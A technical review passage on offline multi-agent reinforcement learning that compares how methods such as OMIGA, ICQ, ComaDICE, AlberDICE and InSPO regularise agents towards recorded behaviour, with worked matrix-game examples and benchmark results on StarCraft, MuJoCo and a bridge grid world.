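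Wang and colleagues found that the best $\alpha$ for OMIGA depends on the data. On HalfCheetah, performance fell when $\alpha$ was too high or too low. On 6h_vs_8z, where the dataset contains enough good play, higher values did better and very small ones did very badly. They used 10 for most tasks, 1 for the medium HalfCheetah data and 2 for the poor 6h_vs_8z data, where staying close to the recorded behaviour is of little use.

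### Different strengths for different agents

All these methods use one regularisation strength for the whole team, although the agents in a dataset may differ in skill. *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) describes data in which one agent acts at random while the others are moderately good. It reports that with existing methods the learned agent often inherits the random behaviour, which harms the whole team.

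The closed-form solution shows why a single regularisation strength suits such data badly. Suppose two agents have five actions each, and the team succeeds only if both choose the right one. Agent 1 was skilled and chose the right action in 90% of its records. In 0.1% of them it took one particular wrong action, whose value the learner mistakenly estimates at 3. Agent 2 acted at random, taking each action 20% of the time. For both agents, the learner estimates the value of the right action at 1 and of all remaining actions at 0.

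| α for agent 1 | α for agent 2 | Agent 1 right | Agent 2 right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 40% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 85% | 75% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 23% | 93% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 95% | 93% | 89% |

When both agents have the same penalty strength, the team succeeds at most 64% of the time. Agent 1 needs a strong penalty to keep it away from the overestimated action, and agent 2 needs a weak one so that it can move away from random behaviour. A weak penalty is also less risky for agent 2 because its records cover all five of its actions well.

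Tuning each agent's regularisation strength by hand quickly becomes impractical, since five candidate values for each of eight agents give 390,625 combinations. *Dynamic Conservative Degree Allocation for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes OMCDA, which sets the strengths during training. OMCDA splits the value function into one part for the return and another for the agents' deviation from the behaviour policy. It can then estimate how much the team's return depends on each agent's deviation and adjust that agent's penalty accordingly.

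*Who Matters Matters*, a 2026 conference paper on the same framework, argues that a uniform penalty constrains critical agents too much and others too little. It scales each agent's penalty by the agent's divergence from its data and its importance to the team. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Who Matters Matters*, an agent's influence is the derivative of the team's estimated return with respect to that agent's KL divergence. A softmax turns these influences into shares that add up to 1, which are used to divide a total amount of conservatism among the agents. More influential agents are allowed to deviate further from the data, so the team deviates most where doing so seems to bring the most reward.

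Both papers report better results than existing methods on multi-agent MuJoCo and StarCraft tasks. However, the mechanism estimates influence from the learned values, so an agent with an overestimated action can look influential because its deviations appear to increase the return. The rule would then weaken the penalty on the agent that needs it most, such as agent 1 in the example.

OMIGA gives agents different regularisation strengths without a separate allocation step. Each agent's effective strength is $\alpha / w_i$, where $w_i$ is its weight in the team's value, so agents with larger weights have weaker penalties.

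## When does a penalty on the whole team split into penalties on its members?

OMIGA trains each agent with its own penalty, which Wang and colleagues derived from a single penalty on the joint policy. Per-agent penalties fail in the XOR game, but the derivation gives the conditions under which they are equivalent to a joint penalty.

### From one joint penalty to one factor per agent

Let $\boldsymbol{o} = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ be everything the agents observe between them. The team maximises its discounted reward, and at every step it pays a penalty of $\alpha \log(\pi(\boldsymbol{a} \mid \boldsymbol{o}) / \mu(\boldsymbol{a} \mid \boldsymbol{o}))$, which on average is $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. For a fixed $Q$, the solution is the closed form for a single learner with the joint action in place of $a$. If $V$ denotes the value of a state after the penalty, it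 reads

$$\pi^*(\boldsymbol{a} \mid \boldsymbol{o}) = \mu(\boldsymbol{a} \mid \boldsymbol{o}) \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{a}) - V(\boldsymbol{o})}{\alpha}\right), \qquad V(\boldsymbol{o}) = \alpha \log \sum_{\boldsymbol{a}} \mu(\boldsymbol{a} \mid \boldsymbol{o}) \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{a})}{\alpha}\right)$$

This rules out OOD joint actions, but for eight agents with five actions each the sum has 390,625 terms, and the learner does not know $\mu$. Wang and colleagues therefore write both team values as weighted sums of individual values:

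$$Q(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{a}) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, Q_i(o_i,a_i), \qquad V(\boldsymbol{o}) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, V_i(o_i)$$

The weights $w_i \ge 0$ and the offset $b$ depend on $\boldsymbol{o}$ and are the same in both formulas. When we subtract one from the other, the offset cancels and leaves $\sum_i w_i (Q_i - V_i)$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the behaviour policy is also a product, $\mu = \prod_i \mu_i$, the whole solution separates:

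$$\pi^*(\boldsymbol{a} \mid \boldsymbol{o}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i(a_i \mid o_i) \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i(\boldsymbol{o})}{\alpha}\big(Q_i(o_i,a_i) - V_i(o_i)\big)\right)$$

Each factor is the closed form for one agent with regularisation strength $\alpha / w_i$. The probabilities in each factor must sum to 1 for it to be a policy, and this condition determines $V_i$.

A small example confirms that splitting the penalty does not change the result. Two agents each have a right action with an individual value of 1 and a wrong one with a value of 0. Agent 1 has weight 1 and chose the right action in half its records. Agent 2 has weight 2 and chose it in 20% of its records, independently of agent 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the individual formulas give $V_1 = 0.62$ and $V_2 = 0.41$, and the agents choose the right action 73% and 65% of the time. Both choose it 47% of the time, and applying the joint formula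 to the four joint actions gives the same figure.

The split is less exact when each agent sees only part of the environment. The weight $w_i(\boldsymbol{o})$ depends on every agent's observation, but at execution agent $i$ has only $o_i$, so its policy can only average over the situations in which it observes $o_i$.

### Three training steps that use only recorded actions

OMIGA turns the derivation into three losses. The first trains the individual state values:

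$$\min_{V_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i(\boldsymbol{o})}{\alpha}\big(Q_i(o_i,a_i) - V_i(o_i)\big)\right) + \frac{w_i(\boldsymbol{o})\,V_i(o_i)}{\alpha} \right]$$

The exponential term is large when $V_i$ lies below the value of a recorded action, so it pushes $V_i$ up, while the second term pushes it down. They balance exactly where the agent's probabilities sum to 1. If half the recorded actions have value 0, half have value 1 and the weight is 1, then $V_i$ is 0.51 at $\alpha = 10$, 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.93 at $\alpha = 0.1$. So $V_i$ moves from the average recorded value towards the highest one as the penalty weakens, much as the expectile in implicit Q-learning does when $\tau$ rises.

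The second loss trains $Q_i$, $w_i$ and $b$ together:

$$\min_{Q_i,\, w_i,\, b}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ \big(r + \gamma V(\boldsymbol{o}') - Q(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{a})\big)^2 \right]$$

The target uses the next state's value and no next action, so the policy cannot add an unrecorded action to it. This step also trains the weights to reflect how much each agent's choice matters to the team.

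The third step trains each policy by weighted imitation:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i(\boldsymbol{o})}{\alpha}\big(Q_i(o_i,a_i) - V_i(o_i)\big)\right) \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \right]$$

In the example, agent 2's records of the right action get a weight of 3.24 and its other records get 0.44, which raises the share of right actions from 20% to 0.2 × 3.24, or 65%. None of the three steps requires an estimate of $\mu$, because averaging over the records already weights each action by how often the recorded team took it.

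### ICQ and its normalising term

ICQ reached a similar policy formula two years earlier by another route. Policy evaluation needs the average of $Q$ over the learned policy's next actions. Yang and colleagues rewrite it as an average over recorded next actions, each weighted by $\pi/\mu$. The closed form supplies this ratio, so the target becomes

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{a}' \sim \mu}\left[ \frac{1}{Z(s')} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s',\boldsymbol{a}')}{\alpha}\right) Q(s',\boldsymbol{a}') \right], \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{\boldsymbol{a}} \mu(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s) \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,\boldsymbol{a})}{\alpha}\right)$$

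With a very large $\alpha$, all weights are 1 and ICQ estimates the value of the recorded behaviour. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the target approaches the value of the best recorded action.

The normalising term $Z$ is hard to estimate because it is an average over all the actions the recorded team might have taken in one state, and a dataset often has only one record of that state. According to Wang and colleagues, ICQ either trains an extra model of the behaviour policy or applies a softmax across a mini-batch of records, and neither is accurate, especially for continuous actions. The softmax compares records from different states. If two states have one recorded action each, worth 10 and 8, both records should have a weight of 1, but at $\alpha = 1$ the softmax gives the first about seven times the weight of the second, only because its state is better.

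OMIGA's $V_i$ serves the same purpose as $Z$, since $V = \alpha \log Z$, but OMIGA learns it by regression, so the estimate for one state can draw on records of similar states. Because the regression is on exponentials, one record with an overestimated value can dominate a whole batch when $\alpha$ is small.

For teams, Yang and colleagues also assume that $Q$ is a weighted sum of individual values. They train each agent by imitation with weights $\exp(w_i Q_i/\alpha)/Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the agent's own normalising term. If $w_i$ is near zero, the agent just imitates its recorded actions. OMIGA adds the matching split of $V$, the link to the joint penalty and a way to avoid estimating $Z$.

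ICQ's StarCraft datasets have 3,000 trajectories for each of ten maps, split equally among three skill levels. Yang and colleagues report that ICQ outperformed BCQ, CQL and imitation baselines that used the same value decomposition. When they removed the decomposed policy on one map, performance was poor even though the estimated values were below the true ones. Overestimation cannot explain that failure, which suggests that how a method turns team values into individual policies also matters.

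### A more flexible way to combine the values

A weighted sum is a restrictive form for a team's value. Wang and Zhan (2023), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Coupled Value Factorization*, proposed a more flexible one in a method called OMAC:

$$V(\boldsymbol{o}) = \sum_i w_i^v(\boldsymbol{o})\, V_i(o_i) + V_{\text{share}}(\boldsymbol{o}), \qquad Q(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{a}) = V(\boldsymbol{o}) + \sum_i w_i^q(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{a}) \big(Q_i(o_i,a_i) - V_i(o_i)\big)$$

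Since $V_i$ is the highest value among agent $i$'s recorded actions, no term in the last sum can be positive. $Q$ therefore reaches its maximum when every agent picks its own best action, which satisfies the IGM condition. OMAC estimates $V_i$ with an expectile. The two sets of weights share part of their network, so that updating one also affects the other.

The weights $w_i^q$ depend on the joint action, which lets $Q$ represent more payoff functions. But if agent 1's weight changes with agent 2's action, the exponential no longer separates into one factor per agent, as OMIGA requires. OMAC therefore applies a KL constraint to each agent directly instead of deriving it from a joint constraint.

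The more principled derivation made little difference to the scores in StarCraft. The two papers share nine datasets and several identical baseline scores, so the comparison is probably fair. OMIGA has the higher average return on four datasets and OMAC on four, with one tie. The largest gap is on the medium dataset for the map "corridor", where Wang and Zhan report 12.37 for OMAC (standard deviation 0.51) and Wang and colleagues report 11.66 for OMIGA (standard deviation 1.30).

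### OMIGA's results

Wang and colleagues compared OMIGA with ICQ, OMAR and the per-agent versions of BCQ and CQL on 24 datasets, half from StarCraft and half from multi-agent MuJoCo. OMIGA had the highest average return on 22 of them, but it beat the team that produced the data on only about half. In StarCraft, OMIGA fell furthest short of that team on good data. On the map 5m_vs_6m, the team averaged 20.0 and OMIGA 8.25, and no other method scored higher than OMIGA.

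Wang and colleagues also tested whether the global weights matter. One version of OMIGA trained the policies without any weights, and another used weights that depended only on each agent's own observation. Both did worse and were less stable than the full method on HalfCheetah and on the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z, though the paper plots the results without stating the size of the gap. Removing the weights also changes every agent's regularisation strength from $\alpha/w_i$ to $\alpha$, so the first version may have suffered from an unsuitable penalty as well as from missing information. The second version is therefore a better test of whether an agent benefits from training with information about the whole team.

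### Splitting a penalty on the stationary distribution

Bui, Nguyen and Mai (2025), in *ComaDICE*, apply the penalty to the stationary distribution $d^\pi$, which covers the states a team visits as well as its actions. The team maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[r] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{d^{\mu}}\!\left[ f\!\left(\frac{d^{\pi}(s,\boldsymbol{a})}{d^{\mu}(s,\boldsymbol{a})}\right) \right]$$

where $f$ is a convex function that sets the type of divergence, and $f(x) = x \log x$ gives KL. The learner cannot choose $d^\pi$ freely, because the share of time a team spends in a state has to match the rate at which it arrives there. A Lagrange multiplier $\nu(s)$ enforces this condition in each state and behaves like a state value. It defines an advantage

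$$A(s,\boldsymbol{a}) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s)$$

For a given $\nu$, the best ratio $d^\pi/d^\mu$ has a closed form, which for KL is $\exp(A/\alpha - 1)$. With other divergences, the ratio can be zero for poor records, which the learner then ignores. Substituting the best ratio leaves a minimisation over $\nu$ that uses only recorded state-action pairs.

A mixing network combines individual multipliers $\nu_i$ into $\nu$ and individual advantages $q_i - \nu_i$ into $A$. Bui and colleagues prove that the training objective is convex in the individual multipliers if the network has non-negative weights and convex activation functions. In their experiments, they used a weighted sum because it gave more stable results than a two-layer network.

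Each agent then imitates its recorded actions, weighted by the ratio for the whole joint action:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ \frac{d^{\pi}(s,\boldsymbol{a})}{d^{\mu}(s,\boldsymbol{a})}\, \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \right]$$

Fitting a factorised policy to weighted joint records is exactly the same as fitting each agent's policy separately, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. This holds however the recorded team behaved, so ComaDICE does not need the behaviour policy $\mu$ to be a product. It does assume that a factorised policy can represent the solution well enough.

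The baseline scores for MuJoCo are those that Wang and colleagues had published:

| Dataset | Average return in the data | ICQ | OMIGA | ComaDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 2,452 | 755 | 860 | 2,828 |
| Hopper, medium | 724 | 502 | 1,189 | 823 |
| Ant, expert | 2,055 | 2,050 | 2,055 | 2,057 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 2,785 | 2,956 | 3,384 | 4,083 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 1,426 | 2,549 | 3,608 | 2,665 |
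| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 656 | 1,922 | 2,505 | 2,855 |

ComaDICE was best on 10 of the 12 MuJoCo datasets. The Ant results are not very informative, since the leading methods all come close to the recorded average.

Bui and colleagues also tested SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft benchmark that randomises starting positions and unit types. Over its 15 tasks, ComaDICE won 27.0% of battles on average, imitation 22.1%, OMIGA 20.5% and ICQ 16.9%. OMIGA did worse than plain imitation, but the baselines ran with default settings, which may not suit a new benchmark. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that ComaDICE depends heavily on the quality of the recorded behaviour, and a preprint of the paper, *ComaDICE* (2024), adds that this may be unavoidable.

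### What happens if the recorded agents coordinated?

For a factorised policy, we can write the joint penalty as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \mu_i) + \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{a} \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\prod_i \mu_i(a_i)}{\mu(\boldsymbol{a})} \right]$$

OMIGA's per-agent penalties add up to the first term and leave out the second. The second term penalises joint actions that are rarer in the data than the agents' separate action frequencies imply. It is zero if $\mu$ is a product of per-agent policies. In the XOR game with three recorded joint actions, it is infinite for a team that plays the unrecorded action (B,B).

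Switching one agent from A to B raises the recorded reward from 0 to 1, so an exact fit to the three rewards makes $w_i(Q_i(B) - Q_i(A)) = 1$ for both agents, whatever the weights are. Each agent's odds of playing B are therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\exp(1/\alpha)$. The KL version of ComaDICE weights the records of (A,B) and (B,A) $\exp(1/\alpha)$ times as heavily as those of (A,A), and each agent then imitates its own actions in the weighted records.

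| $\alpha$ | (B,B), OMIGA | Average reward | (B,B), ComaDICE | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | −1.79 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The OMIGA column agrees with the experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which OMIGA with a weak constraint settled on (B,B). All three of OMIGA's losses use only recorded actions, so in-sample learning does not prevent this outcome. It keeps unrecorded actions out of the value targets, but it does not control how the agents' individual actions combine when they act.

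ComaDICE's figures, which are calculated rather than measured, suggest that weighting by the joint action limits the damage, because whenever one agent plays B in the data, the other plays A. Each agent still copies its own part of the joint action independently, so (B,B) remains possible.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in Bridge, a small grid world where two agents have to cross a one-person bridge in opposite directions, so one must step back to let the other pass. The dataset mixes two optimal strategies, one for each agent stepping back, and the recorded teams averaged −1.26. On this dataset, OMIGA scored −9.87, worse than separate imitation at −2.21. After the researchers added an equal number of random trajectories, OMIGA scored −13.45 and separate imitation −5.88.

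### Independent behaviour with values that do not add up

Liu and colleagues' other matrix game isolates the assumption about values. Two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 5 for (A,A), 10 for (B,B) and 20 for (C,C), and lose 20 if their actions differ. The recorded agents acted independently, so the behaviour policy is a product of their individual policies and every joint action is in the data.

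OMIGA found (C,C) and earned 20 when the recorded agents chose uniformly, but earned 5 when they chose A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The cause seems to be the additive value function. A least-squares fit to the second dataset gives each action a value equal to its average reward against the recorded partner, which is 0 for A, −17 for B and −16 for C, so both agents prefer A. Applying the joint closed form to the true rewards would favour (C,C) over (A,A) at any $\alpha$ below 3.6, although (C,C) makes up only 1% of the records.

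The team chooses no OOD joint action in this game, but it misses the best joint action in the data because a weighted sum cannot represent that C is good only when both agents choose it.

### Which datasets come close to the assumptions?

The behaviour policy is exactly a product of individual policies if one team produced the data and its members acted separately, each on its own observations. Many benchmark datasets meet this condition. For example, the StarCraft and MuJoCo data that Wang and colleagues used come from MAPPO and HAPPO, online algorithms in which agents act this way. The policy is also a product if the team coordinates through a fixed rule. If robot 1 always goes first, each robot's action is predictable on its own, and the product reproduces the joint behaviour.

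Pooling data from several teams breaks the assumption that agents act independently, but how badly depends on how the teams differ. The KL divergence from the joint behaviour to the product of the individual behaviours measures this, and is zero for independent agents. For an even mix of the joint actions (A,B) and (B,A), it is 0.69. For an even mix of a good team, whose two members each choose the right action 90% of the time, and a weak team, whose members each do so 50% of the time, it is only 0.018, because the weak team also often takes the right actions.

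This may be why OMIGA performed well on data of mixed quality. Wang and colleagues built six StarCraft datasets, each with equal parts of data from two skill levels, and OMIGA had the highest average return on all of them. On the mix of medium and poor data from "corridor" it scored 9.70, against 8.27 for ICQ. These mixtures violate the product assumption, but the two halves of each differ mainly in skill and probably contain few opposing conventions.

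Conventions are also less of a problem if the agents can tell which one is in force. If the robots' earlier movements show whether the day shift or the night shift is at work, each robot's next action may be independent of the other's given that history. The policies must then take the history as an input, and each agent must still guess the convention on its first move.

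## Does updating the agents one after another keep the joint action in the data?

In the XOR game, two agents that learn at the same time both move to B, because each judges B by records in which its partner played A. Sequential updates avoid this conflict because the agents change their policies in turn, and each takes account of the changes the others have already made. AlberDICE, by Matsunaga and colleagues, and InSPO, by Liu and colleagues, both build on this idea, and both found a good pair of actions on every XOR dataset. They exclude OOD joint actions by different means, but both give weaker protection than the XOR results suggest.

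### AlberDICE trains one agent at a time

AlberDICE holds the policies of all agents except agent $i$ fixed and looks for agent $i$'s best response, the policy that does best with those particular teammates. Write $\boldsymbol{a}_{-i}$ for the teammates' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for their current policies. Agent $i$ solves

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[r] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi} \,\|\, d^{\mu}\big), \qquad \pi = \pi_i\, \pi_{-i}$$

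AlberDICE's penalty, like ComaDICE's, compares stationary distributions over states and joint actions. But ComaDICE solves for the whole team at once and then fits one policy per agent, whereas AlberDICE keeps the joint policy factorised throughout.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before training, fit a model of the recorded behaviour that gives the probability of the teammates' actions in a state, given agent $i$'s own action. The model predicts the teammates one by one, so its input grows only linearly with the team.
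2. Choose agent $i$ and give every record a weight

$$\rho_i = \frac{\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)}{\mu(\boldsymbol{a}_{-i} \mid s, a_i)}$$

For each agent $i$ in turn, the method gives every record a weight $\rho_i$, which is how likely the teammates' recorded actions are under their current policies, relative to the data. It draws a batch of records with probability proportional to $\rho_i$, so records of actions the teammates no longer take drop out. On this batch, it learns a function $\nu_i(s)$ that behaves like a state value and defines an advantage $e_i = r - \alpha \log \rho_i + \gamma \nu_i(s') - \nu_i(s)$. It then computes $w_i = \exp(e_i/\alpha - 1)$, an estimate of how much more often the best response would take the recorded action in that state than the recorded agent did. Finally, it extracts the policy, which for a given advantage is $\pi_i \propto \mu_i \exp(e_i/\alpha)$,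 and recomputes the weights for the next agent.

Because $\nu_i$ depends only on the state, AlberDICE needs no value decomposition and trains $\nu_i$ without joint actions that are missing from the dataset. In practice, each agent takes a single gradient step before the next agent updates.

In the XOR game with three recorded joint actions, the exact objective works after one update per agent. Suppose agent 2 copies its records and plays B a third of the time. If agent 1 ever plays B, the team sometimes plays (B,B) and the penalty is infinite, so agent 1's best response is to always play A. Agent 2 then mostly plays B, and the team reaches the best factorised policy that the joint constraint allows.

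The practical algorithm only approximates this, because it averages over records and no record of (B,B) exists for the infinite penalty to apply to. In the same situation, the weights for agent 1 are 4/3 for (A,A) and 2/3 for both (A,B) and (B,A). They average 8/9 instead of 1, and the difference of 1/9 is the probability that the team plays (B,B). Once one agent has settled on B, the records in which it played A rarely enter the batch, which protects the team. Matsunaga and colleagues also add a small conservative penalty that lowers the learned advantage of actions with little support in the batch.

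### Why a shared penalty leads to a stable policy

A joint policy is a Nash policy if no agent can improve the result by changing its own policy alone. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that AlberDICE converges to a Nash policy when the agents take turns solving their problems exactly, in a setting small enough to store every state in a table.

The proof depends on all agents having the same objective. Agent $i$'s problem contains the distribution $d_i(s,a_i)\,\pi_{-i}(\boldsymbol{a}_{-i} \mid s)$, which for a factorised policy equals $d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s)$. The penalty is therefore the same for every agent, and so is the penalised return. Each best response raises this return or leaves it unchanged, and it can't rise for ever because the rewards are bounded. When it stops rising, no agent can improve it alone. This guarantee doesn't extend to agents with separate objectives,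 such as OMAR's.

The theorem concerns a Nash policy of the penalised problem, not of the original task. It also requires a starting joint policy from which a single agent can make progress. Suppose the data for three agents contain only (A,A,A) and (B,B,B), and each agent begins by choosing independently at random between A and B. Agents 2 and 3 will sometimes choose different actions, and the resulting joint action is missing from the data whatever agent 1 does. Every response by agent 1 then has an infinite penalty, so the exact objective can't rank them. With an estimated behaviour policy the penalty is large but finite, which avoids this deadlock.

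### In InSPO, the resampling excludes (B,B)

InSPO replaces the stationary distributions with ordinary value functions. In each round it draws a random order of the agents, and agent $i$ moves towards

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s) \;\propto\; \mu_i(a_i \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(s,a_i)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $Q_i$ averages the team's value over the new policies of the agents already updated in this round and the old policies of those not yet updated. InSPO estimates $Q_i$ from records resampled with the same kind of weight as in AlberDICE. The policy then learns by weighted imitation of the resampled records, so it imitates only the agent's recorded actions.

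The penalty behind this formula is applied per agent. As in the derivation of OMIGA, Liu and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy is a product of individual policies. This assumption is false in the XOR data, where such a penalty is too weak to rule out (B,B).

The resampling makes up for this. Suppose agent 1 moves first and settles on B. The records of (A,A) and (A,B) then have zero weight, so agent 2 sees only (B,A) and imitates its own action there, A. Without resampling, agent 2 would still learn from (A,B) that B is worth 1.

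Agent 1 usually changes gradually, however. If it currently plays B with probability $p$, the records (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A) have weights $2(1-p)$, $1-p$ and $2p$. In the resampled data, agent 2's action A has value $p$ and its action B has value 1, so the update gives

$$\frac{\pi_2(B)}{\pi_2(A)} = \frac{1-p}{2}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right)$$

The same formula holds for agent 1 with the roles reversed. Starting from separate imitation and repeating the two updates until nothing changes gives the following results, leaving out the entropy term that InSPO adds:

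| $\alpha$ | (B,B) without resampling | (B,B) with resampling | Average reward with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With resampling, weakening the constraint makes the team safer, which is the opposite of its effect without resampling. At $\alpha = 1$, the imitation constraint is so strong that neither agent commits to an action. Both settle on playing B 37% of the time, and the team performs no better than with separate imitation. At $\alpha = 0.1$, agent 1 moves almost entirely to B in its first update, and agent 2 responds by moving to A. Liu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 5, so their perfect score on this game probably depends on a weak constraint.

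This protection is harder to keep in larger teams. The weight $\rho_i$ is a product with one factor per teammate, so as teams grow, a few records soon hold nearly all the weight. InSPO therefore takes the $(N-1)$th root of the weight, where $N$ is the number of agents. With two agents this changes nothing. With eight, a record that the teammates' new policies have made 1,000 times less likely gets a weight of $0.001^{1/7} \approx 0.37$ instead of 0.001. Agent $i$ then learns partly from actions that its teammates' new policies rarely choose. Tests on the matrix games and Bridge cannot reveal this problem because each has only two agents.

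### Rare actions and the game with three equilibria

Sequential updates can still settle on a poor Nash policy. The three-action game from the previous section has three equilibria, (A,A), (B,B) and the best one, (C,C). Mismatches are heavily penalised, so against a partner who chose A 80% of the time in the data, the expected value of C is 16 lower than that of A. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent's first update therefore cuts its probability of playing C to about one in 70 million. Its partner then has even less reason to play C.

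Liu and colleagues counter this with an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$, which rewards policies that spread their probability over several actions. The solution becomes

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) \;\propto\; \mu_i(a_i \mid s)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(s,a_i)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

The exponent on $\mu_i$ is now below 1, which brings the probabilities of rare and common actions closer together. An action with $\mu_i = 0$ still has probability zero. InSPO starts with a large $\beta$ and lets it decay.

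With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the two agents update in turn, starting from the recorded frequencies. The first update lowers A from 80% to 73% and raises C to 14%, which makes C slightly less bad for the partner. C becomes the most likely action on the eighth update, and its probability then rises to about 92%. As $\beta$ decays, both agents end up playing C almost always.

The measured results are consistent with this. When the recorded agents chose actions uniformly, OMAR, CFCQL, OMIGA, AlberDICE and InSPO all earned 20. On the biased data, InSPO earned 20 and the other four earned 5, while plain imitation earned −3.47. Without the entropy term, InSPO also stayed at (A,A). Every joint action is in the data here, so the game tests whether a method finds the best recorded behaviour, not whether it avoids OOD joint actions.

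The entropy term has a drawback in larger tasks. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it multiplies an action's imitation weight by more than 500 if the agent took that action once in a thousand records. The values of such actions are the least reliable because they are estimated from the fewest records.

Liu and colleagues prove that InSPO improves with every round and converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent favours better actions but does not always pick the best. One intermediate step of the proof wrongly states that a round of updates finds the best joint policy for the current value function. With $\beta = 0$, the three-equilibrium game is a counterexample, because a round ends at (A,A) although (C,C) scores higher even after the penalty. The improvement result still holds, because no single update lowers the shared objective. The proof also assumes the full joint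 value function and a factorised behaviour policy. The improvement and convergence guarantees don't carry over to the practical algorithm, because each agent learns its own $Q_i$ and leaves out the other agents' penalties.

### Crossing a one-person bridge

Bridge, the grid world from the previous section, tests the same coordination over several steps. In Matsunaga and colleagues' version, both agents start on the bridge, so the only optimal first joint actions are both going left or both going right. The table combines the two papers' average returns on the optimal dataset and on the one with random trajectories added.

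| Method | Optimal data | Optimal and random data |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in the data | −1.26 | −4.56 |
| Separate imitation | −2.21 | −5.88 |
| ICQ | −1.81 | −6.01 |
| OMAR | −6.01 | −6.01 |
| OptiDICE, team version | −2.71 | −1.76 |
| CFCQL | −12.75 | −13.79 |
| OMIGA | −9.87 | −13.45 |
| AlberDICE | −1.27 | −1.29 |
| InSPO | −1.26 | −1.27 |

Only the two sequential methods matched the optimal teams on both datasets. OMAR's agents learned to move towards each other at the start and collided. AlberDICE's agents both went left every time, which is one of the two conventions in the data and doesn't require the agents to signal each other.

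### How often do the learned teams leave the data?

A high return is only indirect evidence that a team stays within the data. Matsunaga and colleagues also measured OOD joint actions directly, on two StarCraft maps with eight agents each. They trained one network to reproduce the output of another, randomly initialised network on the recorded pairs of state and joint action. The trained network's error is small on pairs like those in the data and larger on unfamiliar ones. They called a joint action OOD if the error on it exceeded the error on 99.9% of the recorded pairs. They then applied this test to the joint action each method chose in every recorded state.

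| Method | OOD, 8m_vs_9m | Battles won | OOD, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate imitation | 0.1% | 48% | 0.3% | 45% |
| OptiDICE, team version | 0.1% | 47% | 0.3% | 42% |
| MADTKD | 1.7% | 14% | 0.8% | 18% |
| AlberDICE | 4.8% | 67% | 1.6% | 63% |
| OMAR | 16.5% | 45% | 5.7% | 60% |
| ICQ | 54.7% | 12% | 26.2% | 31% |

The test is built to flag about 0.1% of the recorded joint actions, so imitation's rate on 8m_vs_9m is already about as low as can be expected. AlberDICE chose OOD joint actions about 48 times as often and won far more battles. A policy has to depart from its data to improve on it, and some of the new combinations it produces are flagged but harmless. A very high OOD rate goes with poor results, as ICQ shows, but a low rate does not ensure good ones. MADTKD chose fewer OOD joint actions than AlberDICE and still lost most battles. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z,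 OMAR chose more than three times as many as AlberDICE and won nearly as often.

The low rate for imitation also suggests that these datasets contain few conflicting conventions, since separately copied actions would otherwise often clash. However, the detector measures how unfamiliar a joint action looks, which is not quite the same as whether it lacks support under the behaviour policy. The test also covers only recorded states, so it misses any drift into new ones.

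Varying $\alpha$ gives separate evidence that AlberDICE needs its penalty. On the StarCraft map "corridor", it won no battles at $\alpha = 0.001$ or 0.01, and between 91% and 97% at settings from 0.1 to 1,000. Imitation alone won 90% on that map, so most of this performance could be reached from the data without any policy improvement.

### Equilibrium selection and training time

The Nash policy that AlberDICE stops at depends on its starting point. Matsunaga and colleagues call this its main limitation, and argue that better equilibria tend to attract more starting points. In the three-equilibrium game, the biased data outweigh that tendency.

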